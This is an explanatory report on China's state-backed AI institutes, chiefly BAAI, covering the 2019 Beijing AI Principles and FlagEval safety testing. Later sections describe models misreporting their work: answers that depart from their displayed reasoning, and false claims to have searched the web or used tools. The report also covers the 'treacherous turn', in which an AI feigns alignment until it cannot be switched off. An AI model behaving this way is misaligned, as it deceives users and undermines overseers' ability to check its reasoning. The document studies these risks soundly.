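# The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other state-backed institutes in Chinese AI safety

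## What are China's state-backed AI institutes, and who funds and directs them?

China's central, provincial and city governments fund several large artificial intelligence research institutes. The best known are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou. Each is state-backed in the sense that one of these governments founded it or provides most of its money, though it is neither a ministry nor a company. Another, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, opened in late 2020 to build software that emulates or surpasses human thinking, according to *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, a profile from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

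The institutes are primarily research and computing organisations, and safety is a small part of their work. They matter to AI safety mainly because of frontier risk, which means severe harm from the most capable AI systems, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey that looked for Chinese bodies resembling the British and US AI safety institutes (AISIs), records warnings about frontier risk from senior figures at BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory.

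### Why cities and provinces build them

China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of leading the world by 2030. According to Oxford Analytica's *China's AI plan lays foundation for long-term strength*, ministries, local governments and public institutions work out the concrete policies, and the central government has signalled that it will reward initiative from below. By April 2018, 18 provinces and cities had their own AI plans, with a combined output target of 400 billion yuan for 2020. Tianjin announced a fund of 100 billion yuan to attract research institutions and top talent, with salaries of up to 2 million yuan. Oxford Analytica expected many of the actual sums to be smaller than announced, and the same caution applies to most figures for individual institutes.

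Cities also have their own reasons to back AI institutes. The Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission's draft AI plan for the capital, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, complained of weak original research, dependence on outsiders for some core technologies, a shortage of senior talent and fragmented commercial use. None of these complaints is about safety. A public institute could plausibly remedy the first three, since it can pay scientists to work on problems with no near-term product and buy computing power that a single university department could not afford.

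### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

BAAI, also called the Zhiyuan Institute, opened in November 2018. Beijing Daily names its founders as Beijing's science commission and Haidian District, home to the city's leading universities. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an issue of researcher Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, lists further supporters: the national Ministry of Science and Technology, Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the companies Baidu, Xiaomi and Megvii. Official sponsorship was easy to see at BAAI's annual conference in June 2020, where a vice minister of science and a vice mayor of Beijing spoke at the opening, as the Foreign Affairs Office of Beijing Municipal Government's *2020 BAAI Conference opens online* (2020) reported.

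The city created BAAI to carry out its "Zhiyuan Plan" for AI. The plan called for a joint laboratory that would take on "core basic ethics questions" and promote home-grown innovation, so BAAI, unusually, seems to have had ethics in its brief from the beginning. BAAI aims to rank among the world's top three AI research institutions within its first ten years, and to help make Beijing a leading global centre of AI innovation by 2028.

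BAAI's legal form is somewhat unclear. It calls itself a non-profit research institute in a press release carried by Barchart (2026), as does Digital Watch's *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*. Lab Index's *BAAI*, an anonymous web profile without references, calls it a "private non-enterprise unit" (民办非企业单位), a Chinese legal category for non-profit service bodies. That would fit with the Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission's published 2026 budget, *2026年度部门预算信息公开*, which does not include BAAI among the commission's 19 subordinate units. The same document does, though, make the commission responsible for setting up, managing and serving "new-type R&D institutions", the Chinese term for research bodies that governments support but keep outside the ordinary administrative structure.

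BAAI's budget is uncertain. Lab Index estimates it at 3 to 5 billion yuan (420 to 700 million US dollars) a year but gives no basis for the estimate, and two comparisons cast doubt on it. The science commission's whole budget for 2026 is 10.34 billion yuan, up 8.9 per cent on the year before, partly because the commission wants to increase support for new-type institutions. If the commission funded BAAI alone, the estimated amount would use 29 to 48 per cent of the commission's budget. CSET estimated, with low to moderate confidence, that all public spending on AI research and development in China came to a few billion dollars in 2018. Neither comparison refutes the Lab Index estimate, because BAAI can also draw on district and central funds, and public spending may have grown since 2018.

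The figures for BAAI's staff are firmer. In 2019 BAAI promised to support 100 scientists a year until 2021, each with more than 500,000 yuan annually, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). By late 2021 Beijing Daily counted more than 260 researchers, including 94 part-time "BAAI scholars" and more than 160 full-time researchers and engineers. At the promised rate, 94 scholars would cost about 47 million yuan a year. That excludes full-time salaries and computing, and computing could be very expensive, but the known part of BAAI's spending is far below billions of yuan.

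Huang Tiejun chairs the board and Wang Zhongyuan is president. Huang was previously BAAI's dean, and his predecessor as chairman was Zhang Hongjiang.

In 2019, Ding questioned what BAAI was contributing. Its dean had presented a large image dataset as a BAAI achievement, but the paper behind the dataset came from Megvii and listed BAAI only as one of several sources of support. Ding also wondered why companies would want a joint laboratory with BAAI when they could go straight to Tsinghua. His "cynical take" was that some of this was public relations aimed at officials, though he exempted BAAI's work on ethics and safety. The criticism is weaker now that BAAI has produced many models, but institutes of this kind are still hard to assess because a funder, a convener and a laboratory can all claim credit for the same paper.

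### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory dates from July 2020, when Gong Zheng, the head of the city government, unveiled it at the World AI Conference, the city's annual industry showcase. The city funds the laboratory, and unofficial Chinese sources describe it as a national laboratory. That status would probably bring central government money too, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* treats the status as unconfirmed. There is no reliable public figure for the laboratory's budget.

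The laboratory's stated aims are to support China's AI industry and to become a "globally renowned source of original AI theories and technologies". Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, had founded SenseTime, one of China's largest computer-vision companies, and led the laboratory until his death in late 2023. Zhou Bowen, who had been a researcher at IBM for many years, had succeeded him by mid-2024. Some other researchers have also held positions at both the laboratory and SenseTime. At least one technical standard lists the laboratory under another name, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, alongside a SenseTime subsidiary and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Searching Chinese standards for the laboratory's English name will therefore miss some of its work.

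### Peng Cheng Laboratory

Guangdong province opened Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018, and the city of Shenzhen funds and manages it, according to ChinAI. Its main academic partner is the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology. It also works with the Shenzhen branches of Peking and Tsinghua Universities, the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, and the companies Huawei, Tencent and ZTE. Its director at the time of the 2024 survey was Gao Wen, a computer scientist who in 2018 briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, on the "healthy development" of AI. As with the Shanghai laboratory, some unofficial sources call it a national laboratory, and no reliable budget figure is available.

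It mainly provides computing power. By 2019 it had built CloudBrain 1, a 100-petaflop cluster of Nvidia, Huawei and Chinese AI chips (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). It planned a machine ten times as large for universities, research institutes and small companies to train models on. Ding thought this a more useful contribution than BAAI's, but cautioned that CloudBrain linked computers in several cities, and such a network can't do everything that a single tightly connected supercomputer can. The laboratory also ran a code-hosting site, largely in case the United States cut off access to GitHub, the American platform where most programmers share their work.

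Peng Cheng Laboratory has close links to the Chinese military, so *Chinese AISI Counterparts* judged it less suitable as a foreign partner than the institutes in Beijing and Shanghai.

### Zhejiang Lab

Zhejiang Lab is the oldest of the four. The Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba founded it in 2017, according to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs*, a news report on a study critical of Western research ties with China. It works mainly on large-scale computing for science and industry. Its director, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba Cloud, so Alibaba's involvement has continued since the lab's founding.

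NTD also reports the study's figure for the lab's funding, $1.25 billion from the province between 2021 and 2023, or a little over $400 million a year. This is the largest specific sum published for any of the four. It comes from a single study meant to show how "lavishly resourced" these laboratories are, and NTD is openly hostile to the Chinese government, so an independent check would be welcome. The study's second subject is the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is separate from Shanghai AI Laboratory despite the similar name, so the study's allegations about the institute do not apply to the laboratory.

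### How the institutes differ from ministries, universities and companies

The China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), by contrast, is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which has power over the AI industry. CAICT has carried out third-party evaluations of AI since 2018 and manages an industry alliance that probably gives it a good deal of influence on companies. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance does policy research and brings Chinese and foreign experts together, but it builds no models. Companies do build models, but they have to earn a return.

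The four institutes have public money, professors who often keep their university posts, and engineering teams like those at companies. They can advise, test and help write standards, but they have no legal authority, so a company can ignore them unless a regulator takes up their advice. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet censor and also an AI regulator, must review a generative AI product before a company may offer it to the public. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* concludes that if anyone in China were to block a model over safety concerns, it would likely be the CAC.

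State-backed institutes, universities and private companies are less distinct from one another in China than elsewhere, because the Party has extensive control over universities and the state has considerable influence on private business. State backing is therefore a matter of degree, and the institutes are towards the high end.

These institutes also develop AI. BAAI built WuDao, which Beijing Daily called China's first home-grown model with more than a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. By June 2026 BAAI had released more than 200 models for anyone to download and use, with over a billion downloads by its own count, and had helped launch several start-ups. At its conference that month it launched four agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. 郑 (2026) describes two of them in *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*, a report for the China Securities Journal. One,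 which BAAI developed with Beijing's Anzhen Hospital, reads heart scans. The other, AREX, handles scientific research from the literature survey through the design of experiments to the written paper. Shanghai AI Laboratory trains the Intern family of models. Peng Cheng Laboratory supplied the computing power for PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, two of the most advanced Chinese models of 2021.

BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory each run a public platform that scores AI models from many developers, and each also releases competing models of its own. This gives the institutes a motive to choose tests that favor their own models and to go easy on risks that would slow their own research. But people who train large models know a lot about how they fail, and an evaluator without that experience may test for the wrong things. An outside check on the institutes' results would be worthwhile even if they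 act in good faith.

### "Safety", "security" and AI safety institutes

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (preventing accidents and harm) and security (protection against attack or political threat). A document about "AI *anquan*" may deal with runaway systems, hackers, forbidden political speech, or all three.

Comparing the number of Chinese "AI safety" standards with a foreign total can mislead, because a standard that tests for political content counts the same as one that tests whether a model helps to make nerve agents. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined a set of standards that the CAC issued in March 2025. They require developers to question their models from a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which sounds like the safety testing that Western laboratories do. They also list 31 main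 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. A set of sample questions that a key body in the drafting helped to write includes advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

Anquan covers more than censorship, and some of the 31 risks match international concerns. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, argues that official Chinese usage, which used to refer mainly to national security and sovereign control, has begun to include the dangers that foreign researchers worry about. Colville thinks Western observers have made too much of this change. A September 2024 framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, supports Sheehan to some extent. It lists easier access to biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control among the risks of AI, along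 with misinformation and bias. An accurate count of safety work therefore depends on reading each item to see which risks it addresses.

The term "AI safety institute" has a narrower meaning. Britain and the United States set up the first ones in late 2023 as government-backed technical bodies focused on advanced AI. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* adopts a definition by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, which gives these institutes three core functions: technical research, including testing models for dangerous abilities; work on standards; and cooperation at home and abroad. China had no official equivalent when the survey appeared. Since then, a network of existing institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), has taken on the role of counterpart to the foreign institutes, and cities have set up their own safety bodies. One of these, the Beijing Institute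 of AI Safety and Governance, is another new-type R&D institution under a municipal bureau, according to Beijing Normal University.

### Concordia AI

Much of what English-language readers know about these institutes comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. It publishes regular reports on the field in China, keeps databases of Chinese safety research and testing, and tests models itself.

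Concordia's influence on the literature is greater than a casual reader would notice. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* compiled its list of institutions by reviewing three bodies of English-language writing, one of which was Concordia's publications. It also refers readers to Concordia's databases for the academic and commercial research it leaves out, and its account of Zhou Bowen's plans for Shanghai AI Laboratory relies on a recording of a 2024 speech that Concordia posted online. If the survey and a Concordia report agree about a Chinese institute, the agreement may therefore not be independent confirmation. But the survey also ran its own Chinese-language searches, including searches of government websites, and cites many original Chinese sources.

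Concordia also takes part in the work it describes. In 2024 it joined CAICT in collecting examples of good practice in managing frontier risk, and it later co-wrote Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework for managing that risk. This gives Concordia access that outsiders don't have, but also an interest in the work's success and in good relations with the institutes. City budgets, local newspapers and sceptical readers such as Ding and Colville are useful checks on its account, though they provide far less information about the technical research.

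## What did BAAI's Beijing AI Principles of 2019 say, and did they bind anyone?

The Beijing AI Principles are 15 principles for developing, using and governing AI. BAAI released them on 25 May 2019, six months after it opened. (Many English sources give 28 May, the date on BAAI's web page.) TechNode (2019), a news site on Chinese technology, called them the first declaration of AI principles from China's public sector. They are voluntary and include no way of checking whether anyone follows them. They matter to AI safety mainly because they mention artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work) and superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people). China's national principles, released three weeks later, mention neither.

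### Who wrote and endorsed them

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting and also came to head BAAI's research centre on AI ethics. He and his colleagues had already collected more than 20 sets of AI principles and counted their recurring topics. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) lists these as privacy, confidentiality, security, transparency, accountability and fairness. The list does not include danger from far more capable AI, so Zeng seems to have added a topic that most earlier drafters had left out.

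The English edition of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* lists Peking University, Tsinghua University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as having endorsed the principles on the day of release. It names no individual company, only an industry body called the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) likewise describes a league "involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent". TechNode lists those three companies as endorsers in their own right, but an alliance's endorsement is not a promise by its member companies.

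Companies took part in the consultation before the release, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German think tank. The State Council, China's cabinet, neither wrote nor endorsed the principles, but TechNode thought the Ministry of Science and Technology, as one of BAAI's backers, had very likely approved their publication.

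Zeng told Xinhua that the principles reflected "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". That might be why BAAI published them in English, whereas Baidu and Tencent had mostly discussed their own principles in Chinese.

### What the text asks for

The text has three divisions. Seven principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance.

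Under research and development, the Beijing AI Principles ask that AI benefit humanity and the environment, respect "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights", and serve as many people as possible. They ask developers to consider the ethical, legal and social risks of their products, "take concrete actions to reduce and avoid them", and make systems fairer, more transparent and easier to audit. They also encourage open platforms, so that no company monopolises data.

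The "Control Risks" principle is the closest to technical safety. Under it, developers should keep improving the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of their systems to protect the data, the AI system itself and the environment in which it operates. The English version uses both "safety" and "security" here, the two meanings of the Chinese word *anquan*.

The principles on use are more ordinary. Users should know enough to operate a system as its designers intended and to avoid misusing it. People affected by a system should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data if something unexpected happens. They should also have access to training that helps them adapt to AI.

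In the governance division, the drafters urge caution about applications that could have huge effects on jobs, and call for cooperation across fields, organisations and countries "so as to avoid malicious AI race". They do not define "malicious". A race to build weapons would presumably count, but an ordinary commercial race to release a larger model might not, even if it led companies to cut their testing short. The drafters propose a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis" as the remedy. In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Danit Gal, a technology adviser to a United Nations panel, explains that Zeng derived this from the Chinese idea of harmony, in which forms of life evolve together rather than compete.

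The last principle, "Long-term Planning", encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, and recommends "strategic designs" to ensure that AI always remains beneficial to society and nature. Gal calls this long-term outlook unique among the world's AI principles. That seems too strong, because the Asilomar AI Principles, drawn up by researchers at a 2017 conference in California, had already dealt with superintelligence and racing. The outlook was still unusual for a state-backed institute. TechNode thought the text had more substance than the principles issued a few days earlier by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

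### Could anyone have broken them?

A commitment should tell outsiders who has promised what, by when, and how to check whether it was done. The Beijing AI Principles provide none of this information. They address researchers, developers and users in general, and describe themselves as "an initiative". They set no deadlines, ask for no progress reports, and provide for no inspector or penalty.

The wording would also make a breach hard to establish. A laboratory that makes any effort to improve reliability can claim to be controlling risks. The long-term principle is only that people should encourage research, and it doesn't specify who should pay for it or how much. The Beijing AI Principles don't describe any capability or test result that should lead a developer to stop. A company that knowingly released a dangerous model would have gone against the principle on responsibility, but no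 one had the job of declaring a breach.

The drafters knew that more was necessary, since one governance principle calls for "more specific and detailed guidelines" for particular fields and another calls for regular revision. Wu, BAAI's Huang Tiejun and their colleagues argue similarly in the 2020 survey that ethical principles need workable technical methods behind them, such as adversarial testing (searching for inputs that make a model fail) and formal verification (proving mathematically that a model stays within set limits). They judged these methods too immature for wide commercial use. A strict rule on controllability in 2019 would therefore have been hard to check even if BAAI had wanted one.

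Still, a stronger text was possible. On 31 May 2019 the industry alliance that CAICT manages published a draft pledge for AI companies. Its fifth article, in DigiChina's *Translation*, calls on developers to ensure that humans can supervise a system and promptly take it over, to avoid "loss of system control". Gal points out that another article calls for ethical reviews and industry supervision. The pledge was also voluntary, and only a draft, but a company that held no ethical reviews would at least have visibly failed to follow it. In December 2024 the same alliance obtained safety commitments from named companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies.

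### What became of the principles

The national governance principles followed on 17 June 2019. An expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology wrote them. Its seven members included Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, who was then at the online retailer JD.com and later became director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. New America's *Translation* (2019) lists the members and names Xue Lan of Tsinghua University as chairman.

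The eighth and last national principle ends much as the Beijing text does, with a call for continued research on potential risks and for ensuring that AI always develops in a beneficial direction. BAAI had written "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence", but in the Chinese original the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (2019) wrote only "future, more advanced AI" (未来更高级人工智能). The committee also left out BAAI's warning about a malicious race, though it kept the call for international cooperation.

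BAAI's text may have shaped national policy, but the ministry had set up the committee in March, and the science minister said in May that it was already drafting the national principles. Zeng was working on both documents at about the same time, so the similarities could simply reflect a shared author. The national text doesn't mention BAAI's, and it isn't binding either. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the eight principles as "aspirational".

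The national principles soon overshadowed BAAI's. At BAAI's own conference in October 2019, Li Meng, a vice minister of science, cited the national text as the expression of China's basic attitude to responsible AI, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). In 2021, MERICS considered the national text the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to then.

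Companies had good reason to follow the ministry's version, and SenseTime did. Its *AI 可持续发展白皮书* (2020), a white paper on sustainable AI, goes through all eight national principles and describes what the company is doing about each. It does not mention the Beijing principles, although it cites the Asilomar ones. On the eighth national principle, it repeats the ministry committee's language about finding and resolving risks and about governing products throughout their life cycle. But it omits the final sentence, on future, more advanced AI, which was the only part of the national text that preserved Zeng's long-term concern.

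BAAI produced at least one of the more specific guidelines that the 2019 text had called for, a set of principles on AI for children that MERICS (2021) dates to September 2020. *Artificial Intelligence for Children* asks developers to consider the uncertain long-term effects of AI on children and to avoid sacrificing their development for short-term benefits. The subject is useful, but it is far from frontier risk.

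The principles circulated quickly abroad. A British government blog, FCDO (2019), described them that July as part of China's growing interest in AI ethics, and a German data-protection journal reprinted them in October as *Beijing AI Principles* (2019). Zeng (2020) presented them to the German Ethics Council alongside the national principles. So the text helped start the international conversation Zeng wanted. There is no comparably clear case of a Chinese regulator relying on it or a company changing a product because of it.

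### Cheap signals or an accepted vocabulary?

Critics can fairly call principles of this kind weak evidence of commitment, because an organisation with no intention of changing can sign them as easily as one that means to change, and gain a reputation for responsibility without giving anything up. TechNode complained in 2019 that almost everyone had already published a list of "feel-good sentiments", and wanted technical detail instead. MERICS found that few Chinese companies had turned their ethical commitments into concrete procedures. Megvii, a facial-recognition company and one of BAAI's founding members, appeared to be an exception because it had an AI ethics committee, but one of the committee's listed international members said he had never joined.

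Surveillance is the most serious evidence for this criticism. The Beijing text calls for respect for privacy, freedom and rights, yet MERICS associates Megvii and several other Chinese companies with software for tracking ethnic minorities. MERICS adds that the Party sees no contradiction here, because it ranks political security above individual rights. If so, the principles could not have restrained the state or its suppliers on surveillance. They might still help with frontier risk, since the Party has no comparable interest in losing control of an AI system. But the surveillance case suggests that the government would set them aside wherever safety conflicted with something it wanted.

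Defenders of the principles can concede all this and still argue that the document could make research on the dangers of AGI easier to propose to a cautious department or funder, even if nobody had to do it. After May 2019, a Chinese scientist proposing such research could cite a document supported by the country's leading universities and a state-backed institute. A month later, the scientist could also cite a ministry committee's call for research on more advanced AI.

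Some later events fit this account. Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the security risks of AGI, which *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites. Zeng, by then director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, called for joint research on "potential catastrophic or existential risks posed by advanced AI technologies" in a September 2024 speech, *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*. In early 2026 a commentator from People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed him about why safety should come first in the development of superintelligence, and China Daily published excerpts in English as *Superintelligence development*. Xi Jinping has also spoken of the need to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a July 2026 collection of statements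 compiled by MIRI, an American group that opposes the race to superintelligence.

It is hard to show that the 2019 text caused any of this. Zeng plainly did not need his own document to give him the idea. The 2017 national AI plan had already called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, so the language of control also had other official sources. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) described a rapid rise in official concern five years after BAAI published its principles, and the arrival of ChatGPT and its Chinese competitors in between is a more obvious explanation. Even the five recommendations for AI governance in the 2020 survey by Huang and his co-authors did not include research on long-term risk.

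Grant applications or funding calls that quoted the long-term principle would support its defenders, as would scientists outside Zeng's circle saying that it had made their work easier to publish. The critics' case would be stronger if papers on AGI risk from 2019 to 2022 rarely cited either set of principles, or if BAAI's records showed that nobody consulted the principles before releasing a model. On present evidence, the principles probably helped a small group of scientists justify their work, and SenseTime's omission suggests that the benefit did not extend far into industry.

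## What safety research has BAAI done itself?

BAAI's own safety research is mostly evaluation, in which its engineers put questions to AI models and score the answers. They do this mainly on FlagEval, a public testing platform whose safety tests mostly concern harmful or politically unwelcome content. In 2026, BAAI and several partners added FlagSafe, a platform devoted to safety. BAAI seems to have done less on frontier risk, although a 2025 study by the FlagEval team examines one important part of it, whether people can rely on the reasoning a model displays.

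### A paper on losing control

BAAI's Huang Tiejun also co-wrote a more theoretical paper, published in 2021, on the security risks of AGI with Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* ranks it among the most detailed academic papers in Chinese to propose that very capable AI systems might escape human control.

The paper discusses how hard it is to give a machine the right goal. An AI told to make people smile could satisfy that instruction by making them happy or by stimulating their facial muscles. The paper also discusses the "treacherous turn", an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a system behaves as people intend only until they can no longer switch it off.

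The paper proposes making AI easier to interpret, for instance by building systems that work more like the human brain. It also calls for common standards for parts of the development process, more international cooperation, and evolutionary algorithms that would "endow AGI with human values". An evolutionary algorithm produces many variants of a system, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats. If the score depends on observed behaviour, a system that only pretends to share human values could do as well as one that does, so evolution alone would not rule out a treacherous turn.

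The paper repeatedly links loss of control to "autonomous consciousness". Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist prominent in AI safety, thinks a system could escape control without being conscious. The disagreement may be only about words, as *Chinese AISI Counterparts* points out, but it would matter for testing, because evaluators can check whether a model deceives them or tries to copy itself but have no accepted test for consciousness.

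Whether this counts as BAAI research is debatable, because Huang did not list his BAAI affiliation on the paper. Many BAAI scientists also hold university posts, so counting papers by listed affiliation will miss some of their research, and counting by author will credit BAAI with work that a university paid for.

### How FlagEval tests models

According to BAAI's project notes, reproduced in the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, FlagEval is both an open-source toolkit and a public platform. Users can evaluate foundation models (large general-purpose models) and methods of training, adapting or compressing them. The tasks involve text, images, audio or a combination of these. Most measure capability, such as how well a language model understands and reasons about information.

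Safety falls under the heading "Safety and values", which BAAI's user manual, partly reprinted in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, divides into more than a dozen categories. Seven protect the Chinese state, its ideology or the social order: national image, homeland security, economic security, social security, ideological security, cultural security and political security. Under political security, for example, a model should not produce content that "maliciously slanders" the Communist Party and its leaders.

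Other categories would be familiar to a foreign safety tester. A model should refuse instructions that endanger computer networks, avoid helping with violence, theft or fraud, keep personal information private, and avoid discriminatory language. Further categories cover moral dilemmas, public morality and "family virtues", which include thrift and respect for the elderly.

These descriptions cover what a good answer should be like but include no pass mark, and some are hard to apply. Under the national image category, content should be "objective, fair and accurate" and should also avoid negative comments about the country. An accurate description of an official failure would meet the first requirement but might violate the second. An average across the categories would be even harder to interpret, since a model could improve its average by handling political topics more cautiously while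 remaining just as willing to help a hacker.

When the survey appeared in October 2024, FlagEval had no test of whether a model could cause harm on its own or escape human control. The British AI safety institute was already developing such evaluations, which cover abilities such as persuading people and copying a model onto servers its developer does not control.

The cybersecurity and crime categories come closest to frontier risk, but they test only whether a model agrees to help with an attack. Measuring how much help it could give if someone got past its safeguards would take a capability test. A model might refuse every request in FlagEval and still be able to plan a serious cyberattack for a user who found the right wording. Refusal results are useful for judging a public chatbot, but a government can't use them to judge how dangerous the underlying model is.

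### The evaluation cited at the Seoul summit

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told ministers that two large government-funded Chinese laboratories and a government-affiliated think tank were testing models for threats such as cyberattacks and jailbreaking (wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards). A footnote to his published remarks identifies the laboratories as Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, and cites "a recent evaluation" from BAAI.

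Tse did not describe the design of the tests, list the models or give any scores. He may have meant the large-model evaluation that BAAI presented at a launch event that month. Beijing's science commission posted a notice of the event on 21 May, the day the summit opened, and promised a "scientific, authoritative, fair and open" evaluation system in the headline. Tse's remarks strongly suggest that BAAI was testing models by then, but they give little evidence of how good the tests were.

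In the same speech he credited "several academic labs", not the state institutes, with evaluating model autonomy and the misuse of AI in chemistry and biology. His examples came from researchers at universities and Microsoft Research Asia. Together with the gap in FlagEval, this suggests that the Chinese tests closest to frontier risk in 2024 came from outside BAAI.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, gives government-backed institutes more credit. It reports that at least three of them published "frontier AI safety benchmarks and evaluations", but doesn't name them. If BAAI is one of them, Concordia must be using "frontier" more broadly than *Chinese AISI Counterparts* does, perhaps to include any safety test of an advanced model.

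### The 2025 study of reasoning models

BAAI's most informative safety results come from *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), which the FlagEval team wrote with a Peking University laboratory. The researchers studied "large reasoning models", which write out many intermediate steps before answering. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and several from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

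Old test questions may already be in a model's training data, so the team wrote or collected new ones. For one test they gathered problems from recent university coursework with official solutions, dropped those that almost every model could solve, and kept 41. They ran each problem four times because a reasoning model's answer can change between runs. Where possible they scored answers automatically, using fixed rules, short programs or a second model that compared the answer with a reference solution.

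With only 41 questions, each one is worth about 2.4 percentage points, and a model that gets half of them right has a margin of error of up to about 15 points in either direction. The team admits that many of its error bars are wide and warns readers against overclaiming.

The researchers studied the models' behaviour by giving their reasoning and answers to gpt-4.1-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, with a list of questions. For harmful requests, they asked whether the answer contained enough detail to help someone do harm, and whether the reasoning contained dangerous material even if the final answer was safe. They also asked whether the model had identified the topic as controversial, and whether its answer matched the conclusion and level of certainty in its reasoning. They checked a sample of the grading by hand and found very few "clear and obvious" errors, though this check could have missed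 subtler ones.

The team reports that every reasoning model it investigated sometimes gave an answer that differed from the conclusion of its reasoning. Models also often showed clear uncertainty in their reasoning but then answered confidently. Many leading models claimed to have searched the web or used an external tool when they had no access to one.

These findings matter for frontier risk because one way to supervise an advanced model is to read its reasoning for signs of deception or dangerous plans. If the answer can depart from the reasoning, a supervisor who sees harmless reasoning can't be sure that the answer will be harmless too. The study doesn't show that the models were deceiving anyone on purpose. Unreliability could produce the same mismatch, but in either case the supervisor couldn't rely on the reasoning to predict the answer.

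The team also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be more vulnerable to harmful requests and jailbreaks than proprietary ones, and called for more careful deployment. Part of this difference might come from the services used to access the models, since a company that runs its own model can add filters to block bad requests. The researchers used the companies' official services for most models but other providers for some DeepSeek models. A fairer comparison would run every model with the same filters, or with none.

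The researchers ask companies to reveal more of their models' reasoning, so that users can tell when a model falsely claims to have searched the web. But they also treat dangerous instructions inside the reasoning as a risk in itself, and showing users more of the reasoning would expose more of those instructions. Companies might address both concerns by giving the full reasoning to approved testers and a filtered version to the public, though outsiders would then have to trust the testers.

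The study did not test agents, so it could not show what a model would do with real tools and a long task. Its questions also became outdated quickly. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the team tried the written problems on it once, and it solved most of them. The researchers then decided to stop updating that part of the project and said they had become "very pessimistic" about the remaining value of affordable tests with fixed problems.

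### FlagSafe and the people behind the work

BAAI may next put some of its safety work into its FlagSafe platform. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026), a short notice from May, lists BAAI's partners as Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two other Beijing universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The platform brings together research on "red team" exercises, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses; "blue team" defences against such attacks; and "white box" work, in which researchers look inside a model to explain its behaviour.

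FlagSafe's white-box part could reveal more than FlagEval's questions and answers. A researcher who can see a model's internal workings might detect that it has classified a request as dangerous even when its reply is bland. But the announcement contains no results, so FlagSafe's value is still unknown.

The FlagEval team is BAAI's clearest in-house safety group, although most of its work measures general ability. Lin Yonghua, BAAI's vice president and chief engineer, chairs a working group on evaluating large language models at the IEEE, an international engineering body that writes technical standards. Safety is one of four principles in the group's planned standard, alongside versatility, intelligence and efficiency. BAAI has also contributed to two Chinese national standards on large models, one on general requirements and one on evaluation.

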